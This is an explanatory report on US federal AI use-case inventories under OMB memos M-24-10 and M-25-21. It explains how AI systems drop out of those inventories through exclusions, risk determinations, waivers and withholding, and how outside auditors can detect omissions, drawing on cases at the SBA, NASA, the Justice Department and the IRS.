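# Exemptions in government AI inventories and risk reporting: what they leave out and how to check

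## What government AI inventories are and how a system can drop out of them

A government AI inventory is a list of the ways a public body uses artificial intelligence. In the United States, almost every federal agency outside defense and intelligence must compile one each year. The agency sends it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency budgets and management, and posts a public version on its website. For uses that could seriously affect people, agencies must also test the system, assess in writing what harm it might do, and keep checking it once it is in use.

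These duties come with exemptions, which are rules that excuse a system from listing, assessment or publication. An omission occurs when an agency fails to list a system that the rules require it to list, whether by mistake or by choice. Outsiders often can't tell the two apart, because they see only that the system is missing. Anyone using an inventory to find the government's most consequential AI needs to know how a system can drop out, and at what stage.

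### What agencies report, and to whom

Each entry in an inventory describes an AI use case. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve its decisions or provide some benefit to the public. Use cases are therefore defined by purpose rather than by software, so an agency that uses one language model to answer benefit questions and to summarize medical files has two use cases, while fifty offices that use AI to transcribe meetings can share a single entry.

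An entry lists the name of the use, the problem it should solve, the system's outputs, the vendor and the data behind it. It also records whether the agency considers the use high-impact, a label that triggers further duties. Agencies list uses in development, in pilot and in full operation, and they list a retired use for one more year before dropping it.

Agencies send OMB their whole inventory but can withhold parts of it from the public. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told the trade news site FedScoop that OMB compiles its government-wide file from the inventories agencies have already posted, so the consolidated list on the code-sharing site GitHub has the same gaps. Agencies do not have to report to anyone else, as OMB confirmed for Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Outside auditors depend on cooperation, and OMB officials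 declined to meet with staff of the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, when it reviewed the federal AI requirements (GAO, 2025).

### How the rules developed

The inventories began with *Executive Order 13960*, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2020. It required agencies to list their unclassified, non-sensitive AI uses and excluded defense and national security systems, according to GovCDOIQ's *EO 13960 Promoting the Use of Trustworthy AI in the Federal Government*. Agencies began publishing their lists in June 2022.

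Congress then put the duty into law with the Advancing American AI Act, part of the annual defense bill that became law on December 23, 2022. The act's inventory clause, printed in the U.S. Code's *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* (2022), gave OMB's director 60 days to start requiring inventories from agency heads and keeps the requirement in force for five years. As worded, the statutory duty lapses around the start of 2028 unless Congress renews it.

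OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memo known as M-24-10, made agencies sort the uses in their inventories by risk, which neither the order nor the act had required. The Biden administration issued it on March 28, 2024. Starting with that year's inventory, agencies had to mark each use that was "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" and report how they managed its risks. The memo also created the minimum practices, a set of safeguards for such uses. Every agency now had to have a chief AI officer, who could waive those practices for individual systems.

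A year later, the second Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), dated April 3, 2025. The new memo keeps the inventories, the chief AI officers and a version of the minimum practices. It merges the two risk labels into one, "high-impact," for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must presume that 15 listed categories of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, police face recognition, immigration risk assessments and the detection of benefit fraud.

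Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact uses. From then on, they had to stop using any high-impact AI without those practices in place. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported that several agencies edited their inventories around the deadline. Some added detail, while others removed the high-impact label, so the requirement no longer applied.

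As of early December 2026, OMB appears to have published no instructions for the 2026 inventory, though agencies may have received some that are not public. The 2025 instructions circulated inside government in June 2025, and FedScoop obtained a copy. They required agencies to deliver their inventories to OMB by November 4 and publish them by December 2. The 43-day government shutdown disrupted that schedule, and OMB moved the deadlines to December 22, 2025 and January 28, 2026. M-25-21 and the statute require an inventory every year, with or without new instructions. M-25-21 remains the governing text, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued advice on applying it to hiring as recently as August 2026.

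### The minimum practices and the impact assessment

M-25-21 sets out seven minimum practices. The 2025 inventory includes questions about each, but they often cover much less than the practice requires.

| Minimum practice | What the agency must do | What the inventory asks |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Test for expected real-world outcomes and plan how to reduce risks; if a vendor keeps the model closed, test it by querying it | Whether the agency has tested |
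| AI impact assessment | Write it before deployment and update it periodically | Whether one exists, what the potential impacts are, and whether anyone independent reviewed the use |
| Ongoing monitoring | Test and review periodically for harm, security problems and changes in the system or its setting | Whether a process exists |
| Training | Train operators to interpret the output and act on it | Whether training is sufficient and periodic |
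| Human oversight | Keep people accountable and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe | Whether a fail-safe exists |
| Remedies or appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Whether an appeal process exists |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | What steps the agency has taken |

The AI impact assessment is the most demanding of these. The agency states the system's purpose and expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, and the potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, including the effects of not using the AI. It also gives a reassessment schedule and the costs and savings. Someone at the same agency who had no part in developing the system reviews the document, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

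M-25-21 does not require agencies to publish the assessment. The inventory shows that one exists and includes a short description of possible impacts, but any objections from the reviewer stay in the agency's files.

### Why the totals disagree

Agencies reported 710 AI use cases for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. Published figures for the last increase differ because they use different 2024 counts. OMB published a consolidated 2024 list that December, while several agencies were still late. Government Executive reported a 105% increase by comparing the 2025 total with an early count of 1,757. Late agencies later brought the 2024 list to 2,133, according to FedScoop, which makes the increase 69%, the figure in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The 69% figure is better because the 2025 list, which OMB last updated on April 14, 2026,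 had also had months to include late submissions.

Counts of reporting agencies also differ. Brookings found 41 agencies with documented use cases, while Government Executive gives 56 "submitting agencies." The counts probably differ because an agency can submit without listing any individual use. OMB lets agencies certify as a group 20 kinds of everyday AI use, such as drafting documents or sorting email. An agency with only these uses would count as a submitter but have no individual entries.

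Even the 69% overstates how fast use grew. NASA went from 18 use cases to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started to report research uses it had previously left out, with no major change in what it was doing. Without NASA in either year, the rise is about 51%. The 3,611 entries also include systems that are not in full operation. Roughly 9% were retired, and where agencies gave a stage, nearly 60% were still in pilot or development. But the total omits any AI deployed in agencies by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that the administration launched in 2025. Brookings also warns that agencies report on themselves and that some offices are unsure what to include.

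### Six points where a system can drop out

Suppose a civilian agency buys a tool to help it catch benefit fraud. The tool scores each claim and puts the most suspicious at the top of the investigators' queue. People near the top may wait longer for their money and may have to prove that they are honest. Tools of this kind are ordinary, and they can drop out of an AI inventory in six ways.

A tool stays off the inventory if the Defense Department or an intelligence agency runs it, if it is part of a national security system (a government information system for intelligence, military command or similar work), or if it is purely a research project. The Defense Department doesn't have to list its tools, but its high-impact tools outside national security systems must still follow the minimum practices. A tool must also count as AI to be listed. OMB's definition excludes software that only follows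 rules people wrote, such as a scoring sheet that adds a point for every mismatched address, even if it ranks claimants in the same order as a trained model would. A model trained on past fraud cases counts as AI, however simple it is.

**Omission** happens when a tool is in scope but nobody lists it. The office that bought it may think of it as analytics, or the staff who compile the inventory may never ask about it. Something close to this happened at the Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms. The SBA posted its first inventory in March 2026, two months late. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general found that the inventory left out a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Federal contract records do show a $300,000 deal with the data company Palantir, signed in January, for a "Fraud Prevention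 Pilot and Bootcamp," which appears to be the same work.

**Risk class.** Fraud detection in government services is on the list of presumed high-impact uses. An official can still issue a written decision, which OMB calls a determination, that a particular tool does not qualify, for example because an investigator, not the score, decides each case. The tool then stays on the public list, but the agency does not have to apply the seven practices required for high-impact uses. SBA managers told the inspector general that their loan-fraud pilot was not high-impact, although it could flag loans as fraudulent; the inspector general believed that it was. In 2025, agencies across the government determined that 110 presumed high-impact uses were not high-impact and accepted 445 as high-impact.

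If the agency accepts the label, its chief AI officer can still waive one or more of the practices for the tool in writing, or certify the tool as a pilot. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, but OMB sets no numerical limit on either. A fraud pilot that runs for a year in one large state could affect many claimants before the practices apply in full.

**Withholding.** An agency may take a use out of the public inventory when the law protects the information, for instance under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lists the grounds for refusing to release records. Agencies can easily make this argument for a fraud tool, since applicants who know what the model looks for can evade detection. OMB tells agencies to remove only the protected details where they can, and forbids withholding to prevent embarrassment or conceal inefficiency. Entries withheld in full are also missing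 from the government-wide total.

**Blank risk fields.** Finally, an agency can list a tool under the right label but disclose almost nothing about its risks. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. A blank does not prove that the agency skipped the work. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs may be taking as much care as before and publishing less about it, but that the thinner entries gave her much less confidence. Agencies can legitimately leave these fields blank for pilots, because the information is required only for fully deployed high-impact uses.

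If a system drops out at an early step, the agency doesn't need the later exemptions. The SBA's pilot was never on the list, so no one had to write a determination, seek a waiver or claim a FOIA ground for it.

### Why exemptions exist

The most obvious reason for exemptions is the burden of reporting. AI now comes built into word processors, phones and travel-booking sites, and OMB judged it "impracticable" to require a separate report on every instance in commercial products. A full list would be very long and nearly useless. The burden also falls unevenly across agencies. The 11 small agencies that reported in 2025, each with fewer than 1,000 employees, had 60 use cases among them, and an agency of that size may have few people able to write or review an impact assessment.

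The case for secrecy is stronger for some systems than for others. A public description of an intelligence tool could help the people it targets, and a description of a fraud detection or cybersecurity tool could do the same to a lesser extent. Some details belong to vendors or concern private individuals.

Another reason for exemptions is that reviewers have limited time. A reviewer who has to assess a meeting transcription tool has less time for the model that flags disabled claimants. In 2025 agencies accepted the high-impact label for about one use in eight, and if they chose well, testing and review should focus on those uses. There is a similar case for exempting pilots, because an agency often has to try a tool on a small scale to learn whether it works.

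The current administration also argues that too much caution does harm. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the memo presents the single risk category and the reuse of existing IT approvals as ways to avoid new layers of process. OPM made a similar argument about hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any AI in hiring as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer guidance but objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still not be covered by the safeguards. Both sides agree that the high-impact label does not forbid a use. They disagree about whether the burden of the seven practices outweighs the protection they provide, and for a tool that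 recommends which applicants to hire, Anex-Ries has the stronger argument.

Burden and secrecy are good reasons to leave out detail about AI uses, but weaker reasons to leave out a count of them. M-24-10 required agencies to publish yearly totals of the uses within its scope that they did not list individually, including the Defense Department's. Agencies also had to report how many of these uses affected rights or safety, and the uses' compliance with the minimum practices. OMB dropped these requirements in M-25-21.

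## Checking which agencies and systems the rules leave out

Agencies apply the scope exclusions before they consider risk, and the public list gives no sign of excluded systems. An outside auditor therefore has to start with the wording of each exclusion and work out which systems it could leave out.

OMB's M-25-21 determines which AI needs safeguards, and OMB's 2025 reporting instructions determine which AI goes in the inventory. These two sets of AI don't quite match, so an agency may have to safeguard a system that isn't in its inventory, or list one that doesn't need safeguards.

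### The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies

The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, files no AI inventory. Its exemption comes from the Advancing American AI Act, according to OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), so it is in statute as well as White House policy. The department also doesn't have to publish an AI strategy or certify the everyday uses that other agencies report as a group.

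The Department of Defense still has to follow the minimum practices. The table of duties at the end of M-25-21 exempts only the intelligence agencies from those practices and from reporting determinations and waivers. If a military hospital uses AI to help diagnose patients, the department must test the tool and write an impact assessment, just as the Department of Veterans Affairs must for its hospitals. The department is exempt only if the tool is part of a national security system.

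Outsiders have few ways to see whether the department complies. Under the 2025 instructions, it must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and it had until April 3, 2026 to post a summary of every active waiver. Where a use is too sensitive to describe, the department must still publish how many uses have a waiver and how many practices it has waived for each. As a result, the public should be able to find some record of a Defense system with a waiver, but there is none for a system that meets every practice.

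The intelligence agencies have none of these duties, though OMB encourages them to adopt the practices. The exclusion covers more than the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), because US law also counts the intelligence offices of several civilian departments, including Homeland Security, Energy and the Treasury, as part of the intelligence community. Those departments publish inventories, but the inventories don't show what AI the intelligence offices use.

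### National security systems

This exclusion applies to a system no matter which agency runs it. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 defines a national security system mainly by its function. Systems qualify if they are used for intelligence, cryptology, military command or weapons, are critical to a military or intelligence mission, or hold classified information. Routine business software, such as payroll, logistics and personnel management, doesn't qualify just because a mission depends on it.

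OMB excludes AI only while an agency uses it as a component of a national security system. If an agency uses the same commercial model in a classified intelligence system and a public help line, the rules still cover the help line. The presumed high-impact categories include AI used for attacks that could seriously injure people, but weapons are national security systems by law, so that category can cover little of what the military does in the field.

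For national security systems, M-25-21 refers agencies to other policies: the Defense Department's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence community's ethics principles, and Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. None of them creates a public inventory. On October 24, 2024, President Biden issued a broader memorandum on AI in national security systems and AI used for military or intelligence purposes (Covington, *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). President Trump rescinded it and its associated guidance on June 5, 2026.

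The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave OMB's director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security standards, 90 days to issue a policy on AI in these systems, "including implementation and reporting requirements." The policy, which should match M-25-21 as far as appropriate, was due on September 3, 2026, along with an update of Directive 3000.09 and a classified annex. As of early December, neither the policy nor the updated directive appears to be public.

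For now, the public rules are general duties in the memorandum. Agencies must test their AI for security and function, and may not use it for unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads are accountable for compliance. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to meet "surging demand" for AI while ensuring responsible use.

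Critics and former officials disagree about how much the national security AI memorandum changed. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* is more favorable. In it, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, approves of the testing standards but wants Congress to write the safeguards into law. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change and supports the focus on a human chain of command, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out such a policy. That doubt matters for anyone trying to check compliance, because a chain of command requires officials to report to their superiors but not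 to the public.

The Pentagon's record on autonomous weapons gives some idea of how much information to expect. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets up a review for weapons that can engage targets without a soldier intervening. After a 2023 update to the directive, officials repeatedly declined to tell reporters which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Even a published count might be hard to interpret. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written while that update was pending, points out that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning.

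### Research, and what happened at NASA and the Energy Department

OMB narrowed the research exclusion between its 2024 and 2025 instructions. The 2024 instructions excluded all research and development, using a budget definition that includes work to devise new applications from existing knowledge. The 2025 instructions exclude only basic research, which is done to gain knowledge with no specific application in mind, and applied research, which is done to find ways to meet a specific practical aim.

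Even then, an agency must list the work if the research is meant to produce an AI application for the agency's own use, if the AI already controls or significantly influences a decision or outcome about individuals, or if the agency has approved the AI's move into operations. An astronomer who trains a model to sort galaxies can leave it off the list. The agency must list the project if it wants the model to schedule its telescopes, and it must also list a medical study in which a model influences which patients get treatment.

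M-25-21 includes only the first of those conditions. On a literal reading, the agency running the medical study must list the model but doesn't have to apply the minimum practices to it. Federal rules on research with human subjects would still give the patients some protection. But the model's presence in the inventory doesn't mean the agency applied the minimum practices.

NASA's count rose from 18 use cases to 425, although the agency reported no major change in actual use, which shows how much this boundary can change a total. NASA told FedScoop that it was responding to new reporting requirements and to feedback on its 2024 submission. The extra entries made science the most common category of AI across the government.

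The 407 additional entries gave readers much more to look through but added very little to the list of high-stakes systems. NASA first identified three uses as potentially high-impact, then decided after assessment that they did not qualify. It now reports one high-impact use. The agency says that strict safety standards for human spaceflight keep most of its AI in the research phase. This is NASA's judgment of its own systems, but it supports the argument for a research exclusion.

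The Energy Department's count rose in 2023, when the department said it had received clearer guidance on what counted as research and development, and fell in 2024. In 2025 it rose 330% to 340, which implies a 2024 count of about 79. FedScoop does not explain the 2025 increase, and new systems may account for part of it. These swings deserve more attention than NASA's because the Energy Department has one of the four largest groups of high-impact uses in the government.

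Contractors also complicate the Energy Department's numbers because they run nearly all of its national laboratories. M-25-21 uses a legal definition of "agency" that leaves out government-owned facilities operated by contractors, including defense research laboratories, but the memo also covers AI that others use on an agency's behalf. Two officials could read these rules in good faith and submit very different lists.

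NASA and the Energy Department together account for about 45% of the government-wide increase in reported uses between 2024 and 2025. Without them, the increase falls from 69% to about 40%. The lower figure probably leaves out some real growth at the Energy Department, but it is a safer guide to how fast agencies are adopting AI.

### Software with human-written rules, and the 20 common uses

OMB's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows written rules and software that learns solely by repeating a practice exactly as it observed it, such as a program that replays a clerk's steps. The first exclusion applies only when written rules determine everything the software does, so a fraud score that combines ten hand-written rules with one weight that a computer fitted to past cases counts as AI.

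Unlike the research exclusion, the exclusion for software that applies written rules has no exception for systems that affect people's lives. Such a program can cut off a family's benefits and never enter the inventory. It makes sense to draw a line somewhere, since an AI inventory would otherwise list nearly all government software. People can also read and dispute a written rule much more easily than a trained model. But the family has the same need for notice and an appeal whichever kind of software made the decision, and the AI rules provide them only when it was a trained model.

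The 2025 instructions list 20 common uses that an agency can certify as a group. These include drafting documents and sorting email, but also writing code, managing cybersecurity controls and unlocking phones by face recognition. A high-impact use needs its own entry even if it is on the list.

The list describes office tasks but not how their results are used. One item covers transcribing or summarizing a virtual meeting "or interview." A poor summary of a staff meeting is a nuisance. But if an official decides a benefit claim from an interview summary, the AI may be a principal basis for the decision, and the agency would then have to list it individually. The agency can do that only if someone notices how the official is using the tool.

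General-purpose chatbots make this harder to notice. FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* reported that agencies were giving chatbots directly to employees, who could find their own uses for them. In 2026, Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, told a conference that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. A single line certifying that an agency drafts documents with AI may now cover AI use by a very large workforce.

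### Two older reporting laws

Congress has written reporting duties with many exclusions before, and auditors have measured the result. It passed the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 in response to complaints that the federal government imposed costly duties on others without paying for them. The act requires the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, to identify such mandates in many bills. It also requires agencies to write an impact statement for any rule that would force state, local or tribal governments, or businesses, to spend $100 million or more in a year, adjusted for inflation.

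GAO's *Unfunded Mandates* (2004) tested how much the law covered. The auditors took all 122 major or economically significant final rules issued in 2001 and 2002, set aside those that agencies had identified as mandates, and read the rest for new requirements on anyone outside the federal government. For statutes, they relied on CBO, which supplied 43 examples that imposed costs without crossing the act's thresholds. The auditors also showed their lists to five national associations of state and local governments, which generally agreed that their members saw these measures as mandates.

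Agencies identified 9 of the 122 rules as mandates at or above the threshold. Another 65 imposed new requirements, and at least 29 of those appeared to have financial effects of $100 million or more in a year. By that measure, agencies wrote impact statements for at most about a quarter of the rules with effects that large. CBO identified 5 of the 377 laws that Congress passed in the two years as crossing the thresholds.

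Most of the gap came from the wording of the act. GAO counted 14 exceptions, exclusions and other restrictions for rules. For 26 of the 65 rules, agencies had judged that the spending would fall below the threshold. Most of the others came from independent regulatory agencies, which the act does not cover. One rule restricted fishing off Alaska to protect sea lions and could have reduced the industry's revenue by $225 million to $401 million a year. The agency did not have to prepare a statement because lost revenue isn't spending, and because it had issued the rule without first publishing a proposal. Among the laws, the No Child Left Behind Act was left out because its testing requirements were a condition of federal grants.

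The act may still have done some good. Between 1996 and 2000, CBO identified 59 proposed mandates above the thresholds. Congress never enacted 32 of them and cut the costs of 9 others to below the thresholds. GAO couldn't show that the act caused this, although CBO believed that its estimates had influenced the decisions to cut costs. Complaints about the act's scope continued, and GAO's *Unfunded Mandates* (2005) reports that coverage was by far the most common subject when officials, businesses, academics and advocates commented on the act.

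The AI rules avoid one of those gaps, because M-25-21 covers independent regulatory agencies, which the 2020 executive order on AI left out. But omissions from the AI inventory are harder to count. GAO could count the rules that escaped the impact-statement requirement because agencies publish their rules either way. No general publication lists the AI systems that fall outside the inventory.

The Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act of 2007, which is closer to AI in subject, requires agencies to report to Congress each year on programs that search databases for patterns suggesting terrorism or crime. Its definition of data mining leaves out searches that begin with a particular person, such as a suspect whose contacts an investigator wants to map. It also leaves out programs used solely to detect fraud, waste or abuse in government programs, or to protect government computers.

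An agency could therefore run the benefit-fraud tool described earlier and not have to send Congress a data mining report. Under M-25-21, the same kind of tool is presumed to be high-impact, which is an improvement. The exclusion for searches about a known person is easier to defend, since police have long looked people up. But it makes the duty to report depend on how a search starts, even though the effect on the people it turns up may be the same.

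### What outsiders can measure

| What the rules leave out | When an agency must still list it | What an outsider can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Never, though the minimum practices apply outside national security systems | Published waivers and determinations |
| Intelligence agencies | Never | Nothing |
| National security systems | Never | Nothing directly |
| Basic and applied research | If it is meant to produce an AI tool for the agency, significantly influences outcomes for individuals, or has approval to move into operations | Changes in an agency's entries from year to year |
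| Software with only human-written rules | Never | Some individual systems, through privacy documents |
| The 20 common uses | If the use is high-impact | Which uses an agency certifies, but not how often staff rely on them |

The research exclusion is the easiest to measure. An auditor can compare an agency's inventories for two years and check the start dates of entries that appear for the first time. A system that began operating in 2021 but first appears in the 2025 list reflects a change in reporting, while one that began in 2025 is probably new. This method doesn't work for projects still in development, which have no start date. Entries can also be hard to match across years. FedScoop found that some agencies don't maintain the identification numbers meant for this purpose, and OMB lets agencies remove them from the public version.

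An auditor can compare the agency's certified list of common uses with what the agency has announced about chatbots and other office tools. A large chatbot program with no certified uses suggests a reporting error. If the list is complete, the auditor can ask the agency if anyone has checked whether staff use these tools in decisions about individuals.

Privacy impact assessments help auditors check software that was left out of an inventory as rule-based. Agencies must write them for many systems that handle personal information, whether or not the systems use AI. If an assessment describes automatic scoring or ranking, an auditor can ask whether any weight or cutoff came from data. If one did, the system was in scope and its absence from the inventory is an omission. This method finds individual omissions but can't show how many there are in total.

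Readers can check the Defense Department's public page of waivers and determinations. M-25-21 requires an agency with no active waivers or determinations to say so publicly, so a missing page doesn't show that the department has none. Even a complete page leaves out every system that the department accepted as high-impact and handled without a waiver. The yearly totals that OMB stopped requiring in 2025 would have covered these systems.

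Outsiders can't measure what the rules leave out for national security systems and the intelligence agencies. When a civilian agency says a system is missing from its inventory because it is a national security system, an auditor can still ask which part of the legal definition applies. For a personnel or payroll tool, the agency would need a better explanation than the tool's importance to the mission. Any further checking falls to people with security clearances, such as inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees.

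Those reviewers may soon have more information. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* reports that a companion memorandum sets deadlines of 30 to 120 days for several tasks, including managing inventories of national security systems. Those inventories wouldn't necessarily show which systems use AI, but the overdue AI policy could fill that gap. If the government publishes the policy, the reporting section is the part to read first, to see whether agencies must count their AI uses and whether anyone outside the executive branch will receive the count.

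## Finding systems that should be listed but are not

Because agencies can withhold entries, a system that is missing from the public inventory may still be on the agency's internal list.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, shows how far an agency's internal and public lists can differ. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on the IRS's internal list, which had 126 active uses in June 2025. The IRS had marked 65 of them as sensitive, as research it didn't have to publish, or as both. Only 25 of the other 61 appeared individually in the inventory that the Treasury Department, which oversees the IRS, published in January 2026. Officials said that Treasury or the staff responsible for a use had held back some of the other 36, and the IRS had since retired a few. The public inventory individually listed about one in five of the uses on the internal list.

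### Telling an omission from a lawful exclusion

To argue that an agency should have listed a system, an outsider has to show that the agency uses it, that it meets OMB's definition of AI, and that no exclusion seems to apply. Finally, the outsider can ask the agency whether the system is on the list it sent to OMB and, if not, which exclusion applies. If the agency names an exclusion, anyone can check it against the rules.

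The Justice Department's early AI inventories left out its use of face recognition. *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), by the law enforcement panel of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advised the president, describes the 2022 inventory as a single page with one entry, an FBI system for sorting crime tips. The FBI had used face recognition in criminal investigations for almost a decade, and GAO reported significant use of it by the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Marshals Service and the federal firearms agency. The department's 2023 update added a few uses but no face recognition.

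GAO still concluded in 2023 that the department had met every inventory requirement. When asked to explain, GAO said the department had judged the missing face recognition systems "sensitive." The rules then in force let the department make that judgment without outside review, so the exclusions were lawful.

NAIAC recommended that agencies disclose in general terms which tools they use and withhold only details whose release would substantially undermine an investigation or endanger someone. The chief AI officer would have to approve each exception. The panel included insiders such as an assistant police chief from Miami and Palantir's head of AI. Its argument is especially strong for face recognition, because the FBI had already described its system in a public privacy assessment in 2019.

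The Justice Department listed 315 AI uses for 2025, up from four two years earlier, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. They include the Marshals Service's use of Clearview AI, a face recognition service. The department still withholds some information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, so a system missing from its public list could be either withheld or omitted.

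### Searching contract records and privacy assessments

Contract records are the best place to start because an agency creates them whether or not anyone there thinks of the product as AI. They also cover most systems, at least at the IRS, where about 80% of listed uses involved a contractor.

Searching contract records for "artificial intelligence" can miss AI systems. For example, the order for the Small Business Administration (SBA)'s Palantir pilot has a title that doesn't mention AI on HigherGov, a site that republishes federal contract data. The government's central purchasing office placed the order, so a search limited to contracts the SBA awarded could also miss it. It is better to also search for vendors that appear in other agencies' inventories, and for words that describe what a tool does, such as "fraud," "matching" or "identity verification."

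IRS procurement officials similarly told GAO that their contracts describe the result the agency wants and may not mention the technology. But an official who had tested keyword searches thought they would work, partly because the agency's software had improved. The IRS had already bought a contract management program with an AI search function and listed it in its AI inventory. As of May 2025, the procurement office had no plans to use the program to look for other AI, and thousands of contract documents remained unexamined.

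Matching a contract to an inventory entry has become harder. Agencies were asked for contract numbers in 2024 but only for the vendor's name in 2025, FedScoop reported. Many entries don't include a vendor's name. Only one of the 17 entries from the Justice Department's Civil Division does, though the division may have built some of the other systems itself.

The 2025 form also asks agencies to link to any public privacy impact assessment of the system. An auditor can collect all of the agency's published assessments and read those that the inventory doesn't link to, looking for signs of matching, scoring or prediction. Some of the systems found this way will be in the inventory without a link, so the auditor should look for each one there by name and purpose before calling it missing.

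### Comparing inventories from different years

An entry that disappears from one year to the next is worth asking about, but there are several innocent explanations. Agencies had to list every regression model (a basic statistical method for making predictions), however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024. Officials at NASA and the Energy Department attributed their lower 2024 totals to a clearer definition of research, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Agencies also delete entries when they decide that a tool was never AI.

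FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the department first published its 2023 inventory without the project and added it later. Rekognition is software that analyzes images and can compare faces. The project, listed as "Project Tyr," was at the first stage of development. Its entry described customizing the software to find nudity, weapons and explosives in lawfully acquired images and videos.

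Neither the department nor Amazon clarified whether the FBI could use the software's face recognition features. Amazon said that its 2020 moratorium on police use of face comparison in criminal investigations was still in place and that nothing in the entry showed a violation.

The project was missing from the 2024 inventory. If the FBI had abandoned it during the year, the entry should normally have stayed on the list as retired. The FBI may instead have renamed the project, merged it with another entry, withheld it or left it out by mistake. The FBI listed only 19 uses for 2024, according to FedScoop, so an auditor could easily check them all for one with the same purpose.

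Rekognition appears again in the 2025 inventory, this time for the Marshals Service, which was considering using it to find duplicate prisoner records. The department marked this use as high-impact and left the risk fields blank. The entry covers a different agency's use, so it doesn't show what happened to the FBI's project.

Press reports can point to earlier projects. Nextgov, a government technology news site, reported in 2019 that the FBI was testing Rekognition's face matching on surveillance video. The department did not tell FedScoop whether that test was part of the same project. A heavily redacted FBI record appears to show that the bureau objected to some of the coverage at the time, so the press report is a lead to follow up, not proof of an omission.

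### What GAO found across the government and at the IRS

Auditors can see documents that outsiders can't, but they examine few agencies and don't always look for missing systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compared the fiscal year 2022 inventories of 23 large civilian agencies with the official instructions. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 uses, and three reported none. Only five of the 20 gave comprehensive information on every use, while the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries. Two inventories included software that the agencies later decided was not AI.

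GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories. At least eight of those recommendations were still open in mid-2024. Homeland Security had submitted its next inventory in response, but GAO found that gaps remained. OMB has replaced the instructions twice since the review, so the figure of 15 out of 20 is a poor guide to inventories today. The figure also mainly measured faulty entries, which explains how the Justice Department could pass the review without listing its face recognition systems.

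GAO's review of the IRS, which ran from April 2024 to March 2026, included a search for missing systems. The auditors read agency documents, including some from GAO's other work on the IRS, and interviewed the officials responsible for any systems that seemed missing. They also tested the entries and found that 62 had at least one quality problem. More than a quarter of the uses did not state an expected benefit, and nearly 10% lacked a status or stage of development.

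The IRS pays ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, partly by biometric checks. The company's AI was not on the inventory until GAO raised the matter in a June 2025 report. IRS officials said they hadn't known that ID.me was using AI. The agency then began adding two entries.

The IRS unit that investigates tax crimes had several AI tools for gathering online information to build cases, but none was on the internal inventory in June 2025. Officials said they knew about the AI rules but didn't know they applied to tools from contractors. They also said OMB's 2024 instructions were unclear about commercial products. They found the 2025 instructions clearer and planned to add seven uses. They said they might also have left tools out because an entry could reveal information to people outside law enforcement.

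That last reason is a fair argument for withholding an entry from the public, but a weak one for leaving it off the internal list. The agency needs that list to identify high-impact systems and apply the safeguards. GAO suggested that the unit describe its tools in general terms on the main list and keep the details in a separate one.

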